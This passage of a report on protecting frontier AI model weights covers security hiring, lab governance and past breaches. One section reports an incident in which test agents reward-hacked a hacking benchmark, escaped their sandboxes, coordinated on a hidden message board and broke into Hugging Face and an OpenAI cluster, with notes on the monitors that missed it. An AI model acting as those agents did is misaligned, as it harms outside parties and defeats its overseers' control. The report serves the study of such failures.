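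MATS was looking for experienced people too. Its new track covers the machines, networks and supply chains on which AI runs, and is separate from research on adversarial robustness. Successful applicants to earlier rounds had come from company security teams, chip design, cryptography and government security work. Fellows produce work that a lab's engineers could use, such as a security audit, a prototype defence or a demonstration of an attack. MATS's SL5 Task Force stream requires at least three years in security engineering, infrastructure or something similar. Fellows there help to design and test a prototype data centre meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

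AI safety career programmes mostly steer security experts trained elsewhere into AI safety. That is probably the best use of a programme that lasts a few weeks, since an experienced security engineer can learn the basics of language models much faster than a machine learning student can learn to defend a network.

Some programmes used "security" to mean something other than protecting model weights. For the AI security part of its fellowship, which had an application deadline in January 2026, Anthropic sought people to speed up the use of AI for defending code and infrastructure. That work is valuable and fits the older meaning of "security" in the research agendas, but it would not train many people to protect weights.

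It is unclear how many participants went on to security jobs. AI Security Bootcamp did not report what graduates of its first course were doing when it announced its second. MATS surveyed 123 former fellows in 2025 but grouped their employers into types such as frontier labs and safety organisations, so the results do not distinguish security engineers from interpretability researchers. Engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to answer the survey.

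Older figures suggest that even researchers could not easily get into labs through fellowships. MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension found that within five months 61% of the fellows were working full-time on AI safety, often independently. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It is therefore easier to infer that these programmes lacked security experts from how they chose and taught people than to establish it by counting.

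Lisa Thiergart, who founded the organisation behind the SL5 stream, is an exception. She was a MATS fellow in 2023, when she worked on activation steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal calculations), and later led research at MIRI. Her organisation has since brought together more than 100 security engineering specialists from the labs, US intelligence and elsewhere. The fellowship did not make her a security engineer, but people with her background can evidently organise security engineers.

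### Industry and government as the training ground

Many security people would not call this a failure, because companies and governments have always trained security experts, which a research fellowship never could do. Zabel and Muehlhauser took a similar view in a 2019 post. Their best guess was that newcomers should join a top team at a company like Google, or perhaps an intelligence agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, though the people they consulted disagreed about this. They recommended this path only to those who could accept the risk of not finding a relevant job within a couple of years. One reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

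Anthropic's senior appointments fit this view, because it hired two chief information security officers from large technology companies, with experience a fellowship could not have provided. Jason Clinton became the company's first in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, where he defended Chrome's infrastructure against advanced attackers, according to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*. His successor, Vitaly Gudanets, came from Netflix, The Stack reported.

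Much of the earlier shortage of security experts probably reflected what small non-profits could offer and how late the AI labs began to hire. The candidates in Open Philanthropy's failed search had found large teams, hard technical problems and high pay elsewhere, and a lab could offer all three. Once Anthropic decided to build a security team, the team grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in about two years.

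Still, relying on industry takes time. Karnofsky argued that a company cannot become secure overnight by hiring a great security team, because its working habits take years to develop. Careers also take years to develop. If an engineer needs five years in industry before she is useful against state attackers, someone who followed the advice of 2019 would have been ready in 2024, when Anthropic was about to double its team, but someone who began after the much more prominent appeal of April 2023 would not be ready until 2028.

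It may also be getting harder to become a security expert by working in industry. Bloomfield recommended first jobs such as security analyst, in which beginners traditionally sort through alerts and find out what caused them. Clinton writes that when an alert fires at Anthropic, Claude now reads the logs, looks for the cause and writes the report. He does not mention any cut in junior posts. But the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and they found senior engineers much better than juniors at noticing when an AI's code was badly designed. If the same happens in security teams elsewhere, fewer beginners will get the chance to become experts, even as those teams want more of them.

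## Where security teams sit inside frontier AI labs

Security engineers at an AI lab work in a department with its own chief and budget, separate from the alignment researchers. How much the two groups interact depends a good deal on who they report to, and the labs publish little about that.

### Who leads security

Anthropic has disclosed the most about where its security team sits. The Stack reported that Vitaly Gudanets succeeded Jason Clinton as head of security and that Clinton stayed on as his deputy. When Anthropic announced Rahul Patil as chief technology officer, it put him in charge of engineering, including security, computing infrastructure and the systems that run the models. The head of security presumably reported to Patil, though the announcement did not say so.

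According to Clinton's biography at Databricks, his work covers physical security, compliance, IT and detecting attacks. He also promotes the department's part in Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties security and other safeguards to the capabilities of the company's models. The policy is the clearest formal link between security and safety work at Anthropic.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps to oversee both the safety and the security of models. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety and national security, among other fields. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes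 on most other matters. Shortly before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie.

According to Storyboard18, OpenAI made its first security hire, Matt Knight, in 2020, when it was still a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3. It promoted him to chief information security officer in September 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reports that a few weeks later he began sharing the job with Stuckey, who came from the data company Palantir. Knight resigned in January 2026. OpenAI also has a global head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company does not appear to have published who supervises either post.

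Even less is public about the other three labs. Google DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Lab can draw on their parent companies' large security departments, which also protect email accounts and advertising systems. Neither lab has made clear in public who is responsible for its weights and whom that person reports to, and nor has xAI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Meta's lab occupies a building other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. It is not public whether the person who controls access to the building can also deny senior vice-presidents access to the weights.

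### What a chief information security officer is for

In most large companies, a chief information security officer (CISO) protects things the company owns or would be liable for losing, such as customer records, trade secrets and working computers. The CISO usually reports to the head of technology, the head of operations or the chief executive. A CISO who reports to the head of technology needs that person to fund and tolerate security measures that slow down their own projects. Reporting to the chief executive reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because the chief executive also has products to launch.

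Security departments often justify their budgets by expected loss, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by what it would cost the company. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The same reasoning leads many companies to leave state attackers out of their threat models, because defences against them are expensive and may fail anyway.

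A CISO can often delay a new supplier or a badly written piece of software, but seldom the company's main business. The usual procedure is "risk acceptance", in which the CISO describes a danger in writing and the executive in charge of the project signs to accept it on the company's behalf. If a lab followed this procedure and its CISO thought a computing cluster was too insecure for a training run, the executive responsible for the run could sign the CISO's memo and start anyway. At SL4, RAND requires that the security team be able to overrule product managers, which would take that decision away from the people with a deadline.

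A safety organisation starts by assessing what the model can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the capabilities of its most advanced models and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, a team tests each model before release for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

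The heads of such teams also work on "security", but their concern is what customers do with a model. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, Altman described part of the job as giving defenders the models' hacking skills while keeping attackers from using them.

A lab needs both its security department and its safety organisation to judge the danger of weight theft. The security department is better placed to estimate the chance of a theft (*q* in the earlier worked example), and the safety organisation is better placed to estimate the chance that a theft ends in catastrophe (*h*). Unless they share these estimates, neither can judge how much protection the weights warrant.

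### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board tried to bring security and alignment together in May 2024 by setting up the Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman and the company's heads of security, preparedness and alignment science. That September, Altman left the committee as it became independent of management, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, was also a member, so the committee had expertise in both state espionage and machine learning.

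The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation, and under an agreement with California's attorney general it can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. One weakness, which Stokel-Walker's article also covers, is that many of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the business as well. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for such people not to be dazzled by the potential profits. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and can attend meetings of the business's board but not vote.

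Halting a release may also come too late to protect a model's weights, because a thief can copy them as soon as the training program saves them, possibly months before anyone proposes a release. The committee's authority over procedures could matter much more, provided it treats access to the weights as a safety procedure and hears about disputes early enough.

### One request for access, decided twice

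Suppose a lab has just trained a new model, and 300 researchers want to read its weights directly from the first day. The security chief wants to give only 20 of them access. The rest would use an interface that runs experiments without exposing the weights, which will take six weeks to build. Say that each person with access has a 99.9% chance of not leaking the weights in those six weeks, that a leak would cost the company $3 billion, and that six weeks of slower research would cost it $1 billion. These numbers are all invented.

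The chance of at least one leak is about 26% with 300 people (1 − 0.999^300) and about 2% with 20, so the restriction lowers the risk by about 24 percentage points.

In the usual corporate structure, the chief technology officer manages both the researchers and the security chief, and decides between them. Avoiding a 24% chance of losing $3 billion is worth about $0.7 billion to the company, but the delay costs $1 billion, so the researchers get their access. This is a sensible decision for someone whose job is to look after the company. If the weights then leak, the security chief may well lose their job despite having advised against the access, unless they can point to a signed risk acceptance. The chief executive has to explain the loss to the board, while anyone harmed through use of the stolen model had no say in the decision.

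Now suppose the safety organisation first works out what a thief could do with the model and estimates the harm to other people at $20 billion. The restriction is then worth 24% of $23 billion, or about $5.5 billion, and the safety organisation recommends it. The chief executive still decides, but a committee like OpenAI's could insist on the restriction if he refused. If he gives the 300 access and the weights leak, he has to explain why he ignored the recommendation, and the committee has to explain why it didn't overrule him.

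The second structure also has problems. Some of the 300 are safety researchers, who would lose six weeks with the model they are supposed to test, so the safety group is not a neutral judge either. A board committee meets only occasionally. It might hear about a single request covering 300 people, but access usually spreads through requests for one person at a time, which the committee will not hear about.

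Both decisions also depend on the $1 billion. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customers and staff pay. A lab that had set money aside for a delay would find it easier to say no to the researchers. Sharma also wants any executive who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

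### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a failure at OpenAI involved the work of both kinds of team. OpenAI was testing several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security holes. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions on their own in closed environments. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped their environments, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the company that distributes AI models.

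The Hugging Face incident began as cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents searched for solutions online and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Most already had the answer they needed but kept attacking, with no gain in score, because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some agents reasoned that this was plainly hacking and took no part. Another hesitated, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

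Alignment researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task as its developer intended, but for Hugging Face it was a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI was also a victim, because agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

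In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a series of warnings.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
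| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them to Hugging Face |

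The most instructive response came on 5 July, when the security team treated the problem as an intrusion and handled it competently on those terms. It closed a known hole, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. But the agents still had the same tasks and were still inclined to cheat, and by 8 July they had built another board. A misalignment researcher would have had good reason to ask why the agents were writing to each other at all. OpenAI accepts that the leaders in charge did not understand what the messages meant.

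OpenAI blamed weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment. It conceded in its technical report that some of these signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, the wording Fortune (2026) quoted, but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day. Neither account blames a particular person or department. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but the other outside investigators, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, examined the models' behaviour. The findings about who missed what therefore come mainly from OpenAI.

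### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures would have suited an attempted theft. By 23 July it had shut down the work involving this family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and moved the saved copies from where researchers had kept them into restricted storage. The security chief's side had suddenly won the dispute over access because of the model's own behaviour.

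OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI said it accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls and was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on those controls. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

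OpenAI also acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. It began writing rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning now alert researchers and security engineers together. In the most serious cases, these people should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been a sufficient reason under the new rule.

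OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which it improved after the incident specifically to catch this kind of behaviour, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It already had similar monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI had mostly used them on agents that write code for its staff, so the problem was as much where it chose to use the monitors as the technology itself.

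### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

The labs were also worried about human spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the same figures, from the data firm Revelio Labs, but describes them as recruitment for such jobs. It puts OpenAI's figure at 22, up from nine the year before. Recruitment may not mean completed hires, since the article also quotes a former Secret Service agent who says that both labs are struggling to find people.

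OpenAI raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it wanted at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000 a year. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and offered a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator would look for threats from employees, suppliers and outside attackers, and would work with the human resources, legal and IT departments. 虎嗅网 does not list safety researchers among the investigator's colleagues.

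Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company has told investors that people keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states could pressure employees after they join. At OpenAI, someone hid a recording device behind the television in an executive meeting room.

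These recruits have experience that the fellowships could not teach and that RAND wants in a lab's security team from SL3 upwards. They know how states recruit and pressure people, which most CISOs have never had to learn. It is less clear how much authority they have inside the companies. 虎嗅网 reports that vetting can extend to an employee's finances and social life, but that security teams have no veto and can do little to restrain executives.

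Catching spies doesn't teach anyone much about reward hacking, but the methods for detecting spies and misbehaving models overlap. Insider-risk teams use software that looks for unusual account activity, and unusual use of credentials finally exposed OpenAI's agents on 19 July. The same software can monitor both employees and agents, but the people who read its alerts will need to know that a model may be responsible, and whom to call if it is.

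## The breaches and disputes of 2023 and 2024

Between March 2023 and July 2024, the public learned of a leaked Meta model, intrusions at OpenAI and Microsoft, an engineer's copying of designs at Google, and a dispute over a security memo at OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed that the weights of a closed frontier model were stolen in any of these cases. The failures were of different kinds, so a measure that would have prevented one would often not have helped with another.

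### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for it. Meta approved applicants case by case and sent them download links. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted the models on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download files from one another. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major tech firm's proprietary AI model.

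The leaker had accidentally included a working download link. A programmer known as shawwn (2023) found it and downloaded the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to get the largest one (about 130 gigabytes) in ten minutes. He announced this on Twitter, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a copy on another company's servers, and he assumed thousands of people downloaded it from there.

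He thought the leaker was an approved researcher, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could trace the person through the link. Meta said some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it asked websites to remove copies. If he was right, stronger defences around Meta's servers would not have prevented the leak, because Meta had sent the weights out itself.

People discussed the LLaMA leak mainly as a question of openness. Jeffrey Ladish had warned in 2022 that states would try to steal advanced AI, but The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quotes him predicting personalised spam and phishing. He called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea".

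US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made a similar argument in a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's servers instead. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message asking someone for money while posing as their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find faults, but VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reported experts' view that the letter threatened open-source AI.

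Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so there was nothing left to leak. In July 2024 Zuckerberg cited the danger of theft as a reason for openness. He wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage and that a model fits on a thumb drive, so closing models would not stop China from getting them. Chavez, in *Sam vs Zuck*, compares this with an article by Sam Altman from the same month. Altman also took theft seriously but wanted to prevent it with better data centre security.

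Meta later became more selective. In a letter quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By August 2026 he was again campaigning for American open models to be the best in the world, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

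### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI or other police. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

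The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff meeting, relying on two anonymous sources. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the Times report.

OpenAI's reasons for silence were ordinary for a company. Firms usually have to warn people whose data they lose, whereas research secrets are their own property. But if stolen AI designs could endanger outsiders, those outsiders had an interest in knowing too. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI probably gave up its best chance of checking who the hacker was.

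Some employees feared that China could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way and questioned how seriously the company took security. AI safety researchers elsewhere had not heard of the breach, so they could not react to it.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to align AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of his dismissal in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

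He said he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its weights or key methods. The colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, and management was unhappy with him. The personnel department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

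OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. By his account, the main charge was that he had leaked a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures by showing it to three outside researchers. He replied that staff often sought such feedback and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning.

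OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that these "did not lead to his separation". NDTV quotes a similar statement that specifically covers the concerns he raised with the board. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking to journalists, but he describes the charge differently.

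The accounts also differ on timing. The Times puts the memo after the forum breach, whereas Aschenbrenner says he wrote it before the incident that made him send it to the board. He did not name the incident, and a note to the transcript says that a link previously attached to his remark pointed to the wrong one. He may have meant an incident other than the forum breach. Patel says Aschenbrenner joined when the superalignment team had just started, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, three months after telling staff about the forum breach.

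Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed him, and the dispute is not evidence of theft. Both sides agree that he raised security concerns with the board. An alignment researcher was therefore asking who protected the weights at a time when research agendas mostly left that question to others, and he had to go above management to the board to press it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, called HR's reported response absurd.

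Current and former OpenAI employees published a call for stronger whistleblower protections in the week of the interview, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted. The following month, Wasil and colleagues imagined a lab whose worried employees do not know whom to contact in the government. They proposed regular government interviews with lab employees and a hotline staffed by AI security experts.

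### Microsoft's email

On 19 January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers backed by the Russian state had been reading the email of some of its senior executives and its security and legal staff. The hackers had got in the previous November by trying common passwords on many accounts until they got into one on an old test system without multifactor login. RAND asks for multifactor login even at SL1. Microsoft discovered the intrusion a week before announcing it. At first it said it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that they had accessed some source code.

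This breach was the clearest case of a state attacker, and its target, Microsoft, supplied the computing power for OpenAI, a frontier lab. But the hackers were after email and are not known to have taken any model. Five months later, Aschenbrenner used the case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, to argue that companies cannot keep states out without government help.

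### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the chips, other hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The case did not involve model weights.

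He pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

The case became public on 6 March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began, when the Justice Department announced his arrest. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported four charges of trade secret theft. Google has said it cooperated with investigators.

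Prosecutors later widened the case, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In October the United States sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese investment firm. Ding was appealing by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

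In 2024 Aschenbrenner had presented the arrest as an example of Chinese industrial espionage, and probably "the tip of the iceberg". The judge's ruling weakens the case as evidence of a state operation. The case better supports his other point, that Ding easily evaded security at Google, which likely had the best protection of any lab. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet it had gone on for almost a year.

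Defences designed to protect model weights would probably have missed Ding's 2,000 pages. As plain text, that many pages come to about 6 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 150,000 times larger. If outgoing data were capped so that stealing such a model took 20 years, the pages would still get out in about an hour.

### "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on the same day as his interview with Patel. He wrote its security chapter for people in government as well as people in AI. In it, he compares the labs' secrets to blueprints for bombers and submarines, and complains that the labs protect these secrets no better than an ordinary start-up would.

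The chapter separates weights from "algorithmic secrets", the methods used to build models. Aschenbrenner thought it would matter little if China stole GPT-4's weights. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, because China could use it to build a much more powerful one. He thought adequate protection for weights would take years to develop, so work on it had to begin well before such a model existed. The methods needed protection immediately, because the labs were already inventing the ones that later models would use.

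He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A lead of *t* years in methods is then worth a factor of

10^(0.5*t*)

in computing power, which is 10 for a lead of two years and 100 for four. He guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. On these numbers, one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel that out.

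He also linked security directly to alignment. His argument about theft and races was much the same as the one Bostrom had made about openness in 2017. He thought a careful developer would have time for safety work with a lead of a year or two, but not with a lead of a month or two.

He wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with staff who had security clearances and worked in secure rooms. He answered the objection that this would slow research by arguing that a 10% slowdown hurts a lab that accepts it alone but leaves the country better off if every lab accepts it. He compared American research at 90% of full speed, with its secrets intact, to research at full speed with everything stolen immediately. This comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because real security measures stop only some thefts.

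Much of the chapter's evidence was hearsay: rumours from San Francisco parties, an unnamed security expert, and the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading all the labs' research every night. Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say whether he was right. Chinese developers stayed within months of American ones, but distillation, published research and their own engineers could also explain that.

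Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. A later date would give the labs more time to prepare but would not remove the need for protection. *Against Aschenbrenner* objected to his framing of AI as a contest between nations, arguing that this framing helps bring the contest about. It drew on Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to eliminate threats to humanity because they put national security first. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's reasons for security, but it applies less to the measures themselves, since a lab that wanted international cooperation would also have to keep its weights from terrorists.

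In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan doubted that better security was good. He argued that if anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, so few would invest. On this view, protecting the labs makes the race more attractive. The effect is plausible in the extreme case he describes, but investors gave the labs billions in 2023 and 2024 even though the labs were far from secure against states.

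### Events or capabilities

The warnings began before any of these episodes. In May 2022, Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that states were quite likely to increasingly target AGI developers. They expected AI to offer military advantages, and the leading labs already had valuable intellectual property. The table lists this and other steps alongside the episodes publicly known at the time.

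| Date | Statement or step | Episodes already public |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zabel and Muehlhauser report that experienced AI strategists commonly worry about theft | None |
| May 2022 | Ladish and Heim expect more attacks by states | None |
| April 2023 | 80,000 Hours promotes security careers; Anthropic hires its first security chief | LLaMA |
| July 2023 | AI companies promise the White House that they will protect unreleased weights | LLaMA |
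| October 2023 | RAND publishes an interim version of its report on weights | LLaMA |
| February 2024 | Ladish says labs are not on track to secure their weights | LLaMA, Microsoft |
| June 2024 | Situational Awareness appears | LLaMA, Microsoft, Ding |

Most of these steps came before the public knew about Ding or the OpenAI intrusion, so those two cases can't have started the change outside the companies. The LLaMA leak came early enough to have done so, but people mostly argued about whether Meta should have shared the model. When 80,000 Hours explained its new advice the following month, it cited what people at the labs had told it about hiring.

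Models had meanwhile become much better and more expensive. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the LLaMA leak. People expected later models to be far more dangerous. In June 2024 the Times asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whether someone else owning the company's latest technology could be hugely harmful. "No, probably not," she said. She added that it might speed something up for a bad actor later, but called that very speculative. Aschenbrenner, who disagreed with her about a good deal, also didn't think that the theft of a current model would be a disaster.

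Rising capabilities and money therefore probably explain more of the change than the breaches do, but the breaches supplied better examples. Ladish and Heim had to rely largely on attacks on other kinds of organisation, while Aschenbrenner could describe how an engineer had stolen Google's designs. Aschenbrenner's dismissal also gave the press an individual to write about. The forum intrusion may have had a larger effect inside OpenAI, but Matt Knight, the company's head of security, told the Times that it had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

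The dated statements come mostly from people who already cared about security, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thought. In 2025, *Implications of the AI security gap* still found that people in AI safety had not considered many of the consequences of weak security at the labs. For example, it said that keeping states out would slow safety research a great deal, and that an attacker could cause a catastrophe by sabotage without stealing anything.

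## Rules for protecting model weights and how well labs meet them

Until 2023, labs that guarded their model weights did so mainly for their own benefit, as they would with any trade secret. That year companies began publicly promising to protect them, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York later turned parts of these promises into legal requirements. Most of the rules let each company choose which attackers to defend against, and none provides for routine outside inspections of a lab's defences.

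### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. They would limit access to people whose jobs required it and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Each company would also watch for insider threats as carefully as it did for its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak safeguards for its trade secrets could meet this part of the commitment with equally weak safeguards for its weights.

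Four days later, Anthropic asked for more in a statement called *Frontier Model Security*. It argued that labs should protect advanced models far better than companies protect other commercial technology, and that governments should treat the AI industry somewhat like critical infrastructure. Its main practical proposal was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to the systems where a lab builds and runs its models. Employees must give a reason and get a colleague's approval for access, which lasts a limited time.

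Nevo's example of 50 employees gives an idea of what this could achieve. If each has a 2% chance of being willing to leak the weights, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. The chance that at least two are is

1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 26%,

and those two would still have to find each other. The benefit disappears if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

The White House commitments included no inspections and no penalties. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had made public. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, but the public could not tell which of them had.

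### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

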